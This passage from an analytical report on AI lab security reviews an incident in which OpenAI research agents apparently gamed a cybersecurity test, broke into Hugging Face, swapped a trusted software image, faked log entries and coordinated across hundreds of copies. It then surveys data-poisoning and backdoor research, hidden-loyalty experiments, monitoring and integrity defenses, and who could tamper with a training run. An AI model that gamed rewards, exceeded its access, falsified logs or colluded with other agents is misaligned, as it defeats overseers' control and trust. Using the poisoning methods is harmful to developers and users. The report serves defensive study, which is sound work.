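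OpenAI describes no theft or alteration of model weights. But on July 9 an agent replaced a trusted software image on the package server with one it controlled. Later jobs that requested the trusted image could have received and run the altered one, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. The agent was only trying to pass a test, but a saboteur with the same control could have tried to change the software in sandboxes used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards success. What happens in the sandboxes therefore determines which behavior the training strengthens, even though the sandboxes don't calculate the weights.

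OpenAI found that its agents had already influenced their own training in this way, without any saboteur. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the part of the environment that held the original and copied it. The agent received a reward for this, which made similar behavior more likely in future. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply. A fault in the training setup had produced a model that OpenAI didn't intend. On July 25 the company stopped all use and training of the main model involved and of others derived from it.

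### Insiders that are not people

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behavior over six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. This confirms the central part of OpenAI's account. The investigation did not cover the events in May or the takeover of July 19, so OpenAI is the only source for those.

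These agents fit the usual definition of an insider because they misused access OpenAI had given them for their work. But they differed from human insiders in ways that affect how a lab can defend itself.

Companies look for debts, grievances or foreign contacts that might lead an employee to steal. The agents had none of these, and their behavior was closely tied to faulty tests. ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test they were taking, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

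*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any task. They believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they tried to fool this check, but OpenAI had never implemented it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An analyst who asked what a rational thief would gain from Hugging Face would have been unlikely to predict this attack.

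The agents also acted together on a scale that human insiders rarely could. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Some took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks to get information for the others. A criminal who bribes one employee must still persuade the next, but copies of one model are likely to respond to the same message in the same way. If a lab lets two agents running on the same model approve each other's access to weights, the second approval may add very little security.

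Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily remove what it has left behind. The July 19 agents could use keys from an earlier attack even though they ran in separate tests and on a different model. When a lab dismisses an employee, it can cancel that person's accounts, but after an incident like this one it has to search shared storage for anything a later agent could find and use.

Investigators may not be able to trust the logs either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they noticed were small tests, but they couldn't rule out more skillful ones. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but if not, OpenAI's statement is too strong.

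The agents were easier to watch than people in one respect, because they wrote out their reasoning, including their plans to cheat. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

The conditions were also unusual, because the usual safeguards were off and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype trained for persistence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6% of them. In later experiments, the company found that the instructions and software used in its public products could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a frontier lab has to run experimental models before their safeguards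 are ready, and its research cluster is the natural place to do it.

### What the record leaves out

A successful attack proves that one kind of attacker got past a particular defense at a particular time. An engineer took secrets from Google, hobbyists reached a restricted Anthropic model through a contractor, and AI agents took over part of OpenAI's research environment. A facility that claims to withstand such attackers should be able to explain which of its defenses would have stopped them.

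The number of public cases is much weaker evidence because it depends on how many attacks take place, what share succeeds, how often someone notices and how often someone tells the public. A facility with four times as many breaches as another can have half as many public cases. Suppose two facilities each face 100 attacks. At the first, 5 attacks succeed, staff notice 4 of them and the operator discloses 2. At the second, 20 succeed, staff notice 4 and the operator discloses 1.

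Theft is particularly easy to miss because the owner still has the original. The public knows about the Meta and Mistral leaks because someone published the files. A government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. Customers notice an outage, so the public record probably includes a larger share of attacks on availability than of thefts.

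The absence of a confirmed theft by a state is only mildly reassuring. Suppose five labs had each gone four years without a publicly known theft of their best weights, a total of 20 lab-years. If every theft became public, this would be good evidence of fewer than about 0.15 thefts per lab per year, because at that rate we would expect three thefts and see none only 5% of the time. If only one theft in five became public, the same record would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 per lab per year, or three thefts every four years at each lab.

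Companies also have different reasons to disclose. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public for over a year. Google's loss became public through a prosecution, and ByteDance made a statement only after rumors spread. In 2026 OpenAI published far more about its failures than any other company in the table, although Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in its own tests and found three. A ranking of labs by known incidents would partly measure how hard each lab looked for them and how willing it was to disclose them.

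Outside investigators face similar pressures. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and could remove any nonpublic information from their report. They state that, except where the report says so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. In late July, shortly before this investigation began, METR called for deeper independent investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months, and narrower ones could provide basic facts sooner.

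The record is least useful for comparing facilities. Of the eight cases in the table, only the ByteDance, Amazon and 2026 OpenAI cases mainly involved the machines or sites that do the computing. The others involved documents, a messaging system, a contractor or people who had received a copy of a model. They would probably have happened much the same way if the weights had been in a different data center.

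The facilities also face different attackers. University clusters have rarely held a secret model worth stealing, and few universities could run tens of thousands of frontier agents at once. The lack of a similar incident at a university is therefore almost no evidence that its cluster would have contained OpenAI's agents better.

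## Experiments on altering a model through its training data

A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. None of the recorded incidents involves a confirmed backdoor in a commercial model, so the evidence on how hard one is to plant comes from researchers who alter their own models. These researchers can measure how often the behavior appears with and without the trigger because they chose it, whereas a developer who suspects that someone else has altered a model doesn't know which trigger to test.

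### How few documents are enough

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, used 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more documents, and the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew.

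Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, received either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

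They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough for a reader to notice. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well on both. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the documents' smaller share of the training data.

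The team got a similar result with less compute by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint saved partway through its training. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger did not cause the switch.

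Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Gibberish is easy to teach, and researchers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complicated behavior, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, would need more documents. They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

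The largest model in the study has about 22 times as many weights as the smallest. A model with a trillion weights would be 77 times larger than the largest one tested. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough for such a model, trained on 20 trillion tokens, only one token in 48 million would be poisoned. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment, though nothing in the results suggests that the required number of documents increases with model size.

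### Poisoning the later stages

Fine-tuning uses far less data than the first stage of training, and developers often get some of it from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they altered through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data.

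According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear used only ten training examples to make a model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour. Because this was one small experiment, the figure of ten is much less certain than the figure of 250, but the low cost is believable.

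A backdoor's trigger can be a kind of situation rather than a fixed phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher describes planting the same backdoor of this kind in five open-weight models, with one small fine-tune for each. The models had to recognize the situation from many small cues. Such triggers are harder to teach, and a model may learn to respond to the wrong cue, but a defender can't find them by searching the training data for an odd string of characters.

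On October 6, 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated how an altered model could affect an ordinary software team. In its *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a model with 7 billion weights runs inside OpenAI's Codex coding tool and sends out the project's credentials when the trigger appears. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reports that ProjectDiscovery needed only a public dataset and a rented GPU.

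ProjectDiscovery altered its own copy of the model, so the experiment is not evidence against Alibaba. It shows a risk to people who download models that strangers have modified, especially "abliterated" ones, which have been changed so that they no longer refuse requests. The security of the original developer's cluster doesn't protect these people. ProjectDiscovery also claims that almost none of the tools companies now use would detect such a backdoor, but it sells security products and has an interest in that conclusion.

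### Changing the weights directly

Someone who can write to a finished model's files can add a backdoor without changing its original training data. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. Like some other recent models, it has a built-in memory. The memory consists of a large table of learned values, which the model looks up based on the words it is reading, and a much smaller set of weights that control how those values enter the calculation.

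The researchers left the table unchanged and trained only the smaller set, which has 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model. (Help Net Security reports about 0.02% for a separate experiment on a small model, but the paper gives 0.019% for Qwen.) They then sent the model harmful requests from two standard collections, worded to get around its refusals, and counted how often it gave real help.

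| Model | Trigger present | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The trigger had little effect on the original model, so the alteration must have caused the difference. Still, the backdoor failed on a third to a half of the requests, and Fogel and colleagues trained a separate altered copy for each collection, though the copy made for AdvBench also complied with 45.0% of HarmBench requests that had the trigger. The samples are also small. Zero failures in 50 requests without the trigger is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the altered model may behave slightly worse without it than the table suggests. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered copy got 84% right and the original 87%, a difference that few users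 would notice.

The attack was harder than the figure of 0.019% suggests, because the researchers had full access to the weights and had to train the changes on suitable examples. Still, only about 66 megabytes of data would have to reach the cluster, which is the size of 32.8 million weights at 16 bits each. Strict limits on who can write to the weights would hinder such an attacker more than RAND's caps, which apply only to outgoing traffic.

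Altering a model may require less expertise in future. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) assumes an attacker who can change a model's weights before release, and sets up a test of whether a general-purpose language model can make the edit from an ordinary written description of the desired behavior. If AI models become reliable at this, access to the weight files will be the main remaining obstacle.

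### A triggered fault and a hidden loyalty

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what would trigger the behavior and what the model would do. A hidden loyalty would be much broader, because the model would covertly advance the interests of a particular person, company or state and choose when and how to do so. For example, a coding model with a narrow fault might insert the same security hole whenever it sees a certain phrase, while one loyal to a foreign government might review a thousand changes properly and approve the one flawed change that government needed.

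Researchers have built models that partly behave this way. Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models from the Qwen-2.5 family to take actions that favored a chosen party, but only under specific conditions. Draganov and colleagues (2026) shifted models' sympathies with data that looked harmless. They collected answers to general questions from a model told to love the United Kingdom, removed overt references to the country, and trained other models on what remained. Those models, including GPT-4.1, became more favorable to the United Kingdom, though naming it as a favorite country is much weaker behavior than working secretly on its behalf.

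A model can also favor someone without having been sabotaged. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about its own origins. If that is right, a model's deference to one person is not enough to show that an attacker tampered with it.

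The broad version remains conjecture. No public experiment has produced a model that pursues someone's interests across many situations, decides for itself when to act and hides this from capable auditors. In the most serious scenario, such a model would also help build its successor and pass its loyalty on to it.

Nobody knows how much poisoned data it would take to train a broad loyalty into a model, and the figure of 250 documents doesn't help estimate it. The model would have to learn whom to serve, what that party wants and when acting is too risky, which probably takes many more examples than learning a fixed response to a phrase. More examples would give a filter more chances to catch some of them. Draganov and colleagues' result weakens this argument because their data contained nothing obviously about loyalty, but so far the result applies only to sentiment. A model trying to influence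 its successor would also have to interfere with that successor's data, code or weights, all of which a lab can monitor.

### Filters, tests and signatures

The obvious defense is to remove poisoned data before training. A filter would probably catch Souly and colleagues' gibberish easily. Insecure code is harder to filter out because well-meaning programmers also write plenty of it. Draganov and colleagues tested two strong defenses on their own poisoned data. In one, a language model given an exact description of the attack judged each example. In the other, a separate model rewrote every example. Neither prevented the shift in sympathies.

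Testing the finished model is difficult because a tester has to find the trigger. If the trigger is one of a million plausible phrases and a lab tries 10,000 of them at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the right one. Questioning the model doesn't reliably help either. When auditors with realistic access could only converse with Lamerton and Roger's models, they couldn't distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. Marks and colleagues (2025) had more mixed results from directly questioning models with planted hidden objectives.

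Even when tests reveal odd behavior, its cause may be unclear. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the AI company Cohere reported in October 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried, unasked, to send a test file to a server in Beijing. The attempt failed because the test environment had no internet connection. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, saw such behavior in fewer than one in 100,000 actions and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. Other researchers thought it more likely that the model had learned the behavior from training environments that stored files on Alibaba's servers. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

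Looking inside the model might avoid the need to guess triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoors in language models. It presents them as groundwork for a practical scanner of open-weight models, so a tool with a known error rate is still some way off.

Defenders have had clearer success detecting changes to a model that was originally sound. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. Checking only the memory table would have missed the change, because the attack left every entry in it intact. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to confirm where a model came from before testing its behavior, and to record a missing signature as an open risk.

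Like a hash, a signature can't reveal a backdoor added before the developer signed. A lab also can't simply rely on a second model to monitor the first, because that model can be backdoored too. Bowers and colleagues (2026) used 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for dangerous material. The loss of robustness was small enough to escape notice in adversarial testing.

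### Training a backdoor away

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the trigger slowly became less effective. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more active method on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Their backdoors made an agent delete files, transfer money or take some other harmful action. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the action. The defender first added a second, known backdoor, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor would disappear too.

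Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The others remained at least in part, and in some cases the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. After one form of retraining, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. After another, in which the model acknowledged the known trigger and then declined to act on it, the same was true in 14 of 18 runs.

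An attacker can plant several backdoors at once. These partly protected one another, so the first step erased only about 36% of them, but the second step still worked on most. In a harder test, Huang and colleagues told the defender one of the original triggers. Removing that backdoor directly also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases.

These are the most encouraging results for defenders, but a real defender could not tell whether cleaning had worked on a given model, because checking requires the trigger. The attackers in these experiments also did not try to make their backdoors last, while Cui and colleagues (2026) have studied backdoors designed to survive several rounds of later training. When Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model's internal calculations, the harmful action was gone, but they still found traces of the trigger in the middle layers. Nobody knows whether such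 traces could make a backdoor easier to revive.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found that some backdoors persisted through safety training. Training on adversarial examples, meant to expose and correct bad behavior, could instead teach a model to recognize its backdoor trigger more precisely.

### What a frontier run would add

All these experiments are small by the standards of a frontier lab. The 13-billion-weight model in Souly and colleagues' study took about one six-thousandth of the computing needed to train a trillion-weight model on 20 trillion tokens. Texas A&M's planned cluster could train the smaller model in under a day, and the researchers ran their Pythia experiments on a machine at the University of Birmingham in England. Universities can therefore study these attacks, and someone could train a poisoned model of that size on a university cluster,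 but nobody has published a comparable test on a full frontier run.

An attacker targeting a frontier run would also face obstacles that the experiments left out. Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training set, whereas an outsider would have to get them onto websites that a lab collects and then past the lab's filters. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued that getting malicious text onto such websites is practical. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open training set. That is about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for the largest model in Souly and colleagues' 2025 study.

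Filtering could considerably increase the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. If a lab's filter removed 99% of them, the attacker would have to submit 25,000 for 250 to remain. In practice, a filter would probably remove either nearly all of the documents or very few, because documents that teach the same trigger resemble one another, and a filter that catches one may catch the rest. Labs don't publish how well their filters catch deliberately poisoned documents, and an attacker who can't test documents against a filter doesn't know either.

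Later training, audits and monitoring during use would each give the lab another chance to stop an attack. The lab can also inspect the data and the model for months after the attacker has committed to a method. A backdoor that survives might still do little damage if a monitor blocks the harmful action when the trigger appears. None of the experiments combined these defenses, so multiplying their success rates wouldn't give the probability that an attack on a frontier model would work.

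The same defenses are less effective against insiders. An employee or agent able to add data after the filter, or to write to a checkpoint, bypasses the steps that make the attack hard for an outsider, and 250 extra documents are hard to find among billions.

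## Who could compromise a training run in each kind of facility

A facility's grade for theft is a poor guide to how well it resists tampering. A thief has to read the weights and get terabytes of data out of the facility, while someone tampering with a training run needs write access at just one point between the raw data and the finished model. For example, an employee can alter a model by adding a few documents to the training data after the lab has filtered it.

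### Terabytes out, a megabyte in

Suppose a cluster holds a two-terabyte model and its outside connections carry at most one megabyte a second in each direction. Copying the weights out would take at least about 23 days. A megabyte of altered data can enter in a second, and the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments total only one or two megabytes.

Tightening the limit on incoming data wouldn't help much, because training needs that data. At about four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of text take up 80 terabytes, so a megabyte of poisoned text would be about one part in 80 million. RAND concentrated on weights partly because developers have less control over training data, which they often scrape from public sources or buy from aggregators. That makes the data a natural place to start for someone who wants to tamper with a training run.

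The 23-day figure assumes that the limit applies to all outgoing data combined. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a thief who controls 10,000 servers and has each send a different ten-thousandth of the model. Each server would send only 200 megabytes, which takes just over three minutes at one megabyte a second. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* therefore considers a cap on the total data leaving a lab's inference servers. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that two terabytes would take 2,000 days to leave at one gigabyte a day.

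Theft and tampering also give defenders different amounts of time. If a theft takes 23 days, the security team has that long to notice it, but the developer can't get the copy back once it has left. Tampering can take only a second, but the developer has the rest of the training run and all the tests before release to find the change. A developer that finds it can return to a checkpoint from before the tampering and lose only the work done since.

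### The IAPS integrity framework

Banerjee and Aarne wrote *AI Integrity* for IAPS to begin mapping these threats. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes broad political bias, backdoors and secret loyalties. They expect developers to notice sabotage and bias fairly easily, because both show up in ordinary tests. But in an earlier essay, Banerjee wrote that some sabotage could make a model worse at real work without lowering its test scores, and that a developer who sees a lower score may struggle to find the cause.

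The framework then covers how much access each attack needs. An outsider can poison the public text used in the first stage of training but can't control whether the poisoned text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Data for later stages is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that labs also check this data less strictly. User feedback is an exception, because if a lab trains on thumbs-up ratings, outsiders can coax bad answers out of the model and then give them a thumbs-up.

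Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because random damage sharply raises the model's error, which developers routinely log at each checkpoint. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may not check the log. The argument also applies only to crude damage. Fogel and colleagues made a small, targeted edit to an open-weight model, and it hardly affected the model's ordinary answers, so it might not stand out in such a log.

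They worry more about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. A swap avoids every check on the training data. Theft can also lead to tampering, since attackers who have stolen the weights can take their time altering them on another cluster before trying to put them back.

*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research group Forethought, describes three levels of preparation. The best-prepared lab prevents model swaps, audits its finished models and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. A less prepared lab lacks the record, and the least prepared lab only audits its models. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier companies were at the lowest level. That was a guess in a rough research note, and Anthropic has since built a prototype for detecting swapped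 models.

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to develop three levels of integrity protection against the same attackers as RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. They list the subjects a standard should cover, such as the origin of data and the monitoring of insiders, but they don't assign specific controls to each level, so nobody can yet use their framework to grade a cluster.

### What the defenses do and what they cost

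The framework combines four approaches: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in use in case someone has compromised it. Infrastructure security depends most on where training takes place.

A lab can compute a hash of each dataset, program and checkpoint and sign the list with a cryptographic key. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that does this automatically for a whole training job. It works only if users can't run their own code during training, since that code could falsify the record. Frontier researchers change their code constantly, so this rule would greatly restrict their experiments.

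The most thorough record would include the weights, gradients and data batch at every training step. For a trillion-weight model trained in 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps cuts this to 200 terabytes, but then an attacker could interfere between snapshots.

**Reproducible steps.** An auditor can't currently rely on rerunning part of the training and comparing hashes, because repeating a step doesn't always give the same weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round after each addition, the order slightly affects the result. These differences accumulate over millions of steps, so two honest runs on the same machines end with different weights.

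Forcing a fixed order usually slows the run somewhat, and repeating a whole run doubles the computing bill. An auditor could instead repeat a random 1% of the segments. That would have only a 1% chance of catching interference in a single segment, but about a 63% chance if the attacker had interfered in 100 of 10,000. It would never catch poisoned data in the recorded dataset, because the rerun would use the same data.

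Separation of duties would require two or more people to approve any change to a dataset, a filter or the model in public use. Different teams would also build different parts of the filter, so that no one person would know how to get past all of it. Approvals cause delays, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that dividing the knowledge may produce worse filters and leave a few people with unusual power. They also warn that senior executives can often override security controls. A chief executive who is exempt from the rules may have both the access and a motive to compromise the model.

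**Storage and filter checks.** A lab can keep its datasets on write-once storage, with copies in several places. Three copies of an 80-terabyte dataset are cheap by a lab's standards, but engineers have to make a new version for every correction. To check that nobody has weakened a filter, the lab can plant samples that the filter should catch. If a filter normally stops 99% of them, about ten in 1,000 will get through, so the lab should investigate if 200 do.

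A lab with a trustworthy record of its training data could also run the entire set back through the finished model and watch for bad behavior, as Banerjee suggests. This could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. Running a token through the model takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so the check would add at least a third to the computing needed for the run. The lab might also need to know what sort of misbehavior to look for.

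Comparing the deployed weights with a signed reference takes much less work and detects the swap directly. It is probably the best place for a lab to start.

### Attackers and facilities

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each kind of actor could tamper with training at each kind of facility. "Demonstrated" means researchers or testers have carried out the key step, either changing a model or taking control of someone else's software on such a cluster. "Incident" means there is a recorded case of someone with this kind of access interfering with such a facility or gaining the control needed to do so. "Argued" means the claim is supported only by reasoning. No entry represents a confirmed backdoor in a frontier model.

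| Actor | Lab's own or dedicated site | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | University or open national-laboratory cluster | Classified machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data contributor | Demonstrated on small models | Demonstrated on small models | Demonstrated on small models | Demonstrated on small models | Demonstrated on small models |
| Software supplier | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
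| Fellow tenant or user | No outside tenants | Argued | Demonstrated | Incident | Argued |
| Cloud operator's or computing center's staff | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Employee of the lab or member of the training team | Incident | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Criminal group | Argued | Argued | Demonstrated, as a tenant | Incident, intruders unidentified | Argued |
| State | Argued | Argued (incident for outages only) | Demonstrated, as a tenant | Incident, intruders unidentified | Argued |
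| AI agent | Incident | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |

**Outside data contributors.** This row is the same for every kind of facility because poisoned text has the same effect on any machine that trains on it. Isolating a classified network doesn't help if its operators bring in a poisoned dataset.

It is unclear whether an outsider has already done this to a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher, backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. Their source is an account that Pliny cowrote. In his earlier essay, Banerjee said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned repositories, though he may have learned of the case later. The essay describes a different case, involving Grok 4. Pliny had posted on the social network X many prompts for getting around models' safeguards, xAI trained Grok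 4 on posts from X, and typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. If that account is right, public text accidentally created a working trigger in a major model.

An altered package from a software supplier could reach every facility that installs it, and RAND's experts thought criminal syndicates had a good chance of compromising machine-learning software. One of OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image, which showed how this might work inside a lab, but the agent was already on the lab's network. None of the recorded cases involves a supplier that altered a customer's training run.

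On shared clusters, fellow tenants and cloud staff could compromise a training run. SemiAnalysis ran code in another customer's account at a neocloud. That cluster served finished models, but the same control over a training job would let an intruder change its code or data. The intruders who broke into university clusters in 2020 logged in as ordinary users and gained administrator rights on at least one machine.

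The entries for a cloud company's staff are marked "argued" because there is no public case of them interfering with a training run. The lack of cases is weak reassurance, since the customer might be unable to see it happen.

**Employees.** The main case is an intern at ByteDance, although the company disputes how much harm the intern did. Martin and Mercer write in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that most known insiders turn against their organization after joining it. Vetting applicants therefore misses most of them. They also note that insiders typically acquire more access than their jobs provide, and that those recruited and directed by a hostile state can do the most harm.

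Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal groups off their list of main threats because tampering pays less than ransomware or selling stolen weights. A gang might bias a model that investors use for trading advice and profit from the price changes, but Banerjee and Aarne consider this too difficult for the likely return. A gang could also halt a run and demand a ransom, which wouldn't require a hidden change to the model. Terrorist groups have political motives, but Banerjee and Aarne expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public data.

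States come first on their list. States have money, know of undisclosed software flaws and have a record of sabotage. Banerjee's essay mentions Stuxnet, malicious software widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. States also have reasons to hold back, since being caught could bring retaliation and using a secret flaw may expose it.

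**AI agents.** OpenAI's agents took over an internal server and sometimes earned rewards for breaking the rules, which affected their training. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that internal models can greatly increase the damage a human insider could do. An employee with little hacking skill might get an agent to do the difficult part of an attack.

The incidents involving employees and agents are in the first column because the developer had granted them access. The same access would probably work on rented machines, so the "argued" entries next to them don't mean a rented site is safer.

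### If an attacker can break a lab, can it break every weaker site?

An attacker who can steal weights from a facility at one security level can usually steal them from a facility at a lower level, because each of RAND's classes of attacker can do everything the lower classes can. For example, if an SL2 site and an SL4 site hold the same weights, an outsider who can steal them from the SL4 site can almost certainly steal them from the SL2 site.

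No single scale measures protection against tampering. Suppose a lab tightly limits outgoing traffic but trains on newly scraped web pages, while a university doesn't limit outgoing traffic but trains on a fixed public dataset whose hash it checks. The lab is better protected against theft but more exposed to a stranger who plants text on the web, so calling the university "weaker" without naming the attack would be misleading. Even for secrecy, RAND needed a second scale for algorithmic insights because, unlike weights, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

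Some attackers also rely more on their position than their skill, so they might be able to interfere with a strong facility but have no way into a weaker one. An intern who can disrupt training at ByteDance has no account on a campus cluster in Texas, however poor its defenses. OpenAI's agents had a shared login to one company's server. A government may have the power to order a cloud company in its own country to cooperate, but it can't do the same to a less secure cluster abroad.

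If an outsider can get into a lab through an unknown flaw in a common job scheduler, the same method will probably work at any other site that uses that scheduler and has no better protection around it. Whether such a site is compromised also depends on whether the attacker wants to target it.

### Do weaker sites make a lab's run safer?

A badly protected university cluster may draw some criminals who want free computing time away from a lab, because they can get much the same thing from either.

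An attacker who wants to change a particular model can't get the same result by attacking a different one. Suppose a state values a hidden alteration to a lab's widely used model at 1,000 and the same alteration to a university's model at 1 (the numbers are invented). A 5% chance of success at the lab is worth 50 to the state, far more than certain success at the university, so the university's weaker security doesn't divert the state from the lab. The state would also use its best people and the best security flaws it knows of against the lab, so the lab may need much better defenses than the university just to have the same chance of avoiding a compromise.

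A weak site can make the lab less safe if the two are connected. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of altering a run through the lab's own systems and a 5% chance through each of five suppliers or rented sites that can change the lab's data or software. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 24% chance of succeeding through at least one route. Making the lab's own systems perfectly secure would reduce this only to about 23%.

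Such connections already exist through contractors, machines that pass between neocloud customers, and researchers with accounts on several clusters. A lab researcher who still has an account at a former university could create a similar link, unless the lab prevents staff from reusing keys.

An attacker can also use another cluster to prepare an attack on the lab. Researchers have planted backdoors in open-weight models on modest hardware, so someone could develop a method elsewhere, or prepare an altered copy to swap in, without triggering any of the lab's alarms. The attacker can rent a cluster for this instead of breaking into a poorly secured one.

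### Could a state already do it?

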